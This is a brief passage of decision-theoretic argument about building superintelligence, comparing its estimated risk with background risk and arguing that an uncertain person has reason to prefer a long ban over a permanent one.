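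Not everyone has such settled values, so better evidence could still change many people's minds. If researchers reduced the risk from superintelligence to 5% and the background risk stayed the same, even a person who put v at 1 should want to build superintelligence, since humanity would be more likely to survive with it than without it. A person with no idea what v is has a reason to prefer a long ban to a permanent one, because a later generation can still build superintelligence if an earlier one refused, but may be unable to get rid of one that it regrets.
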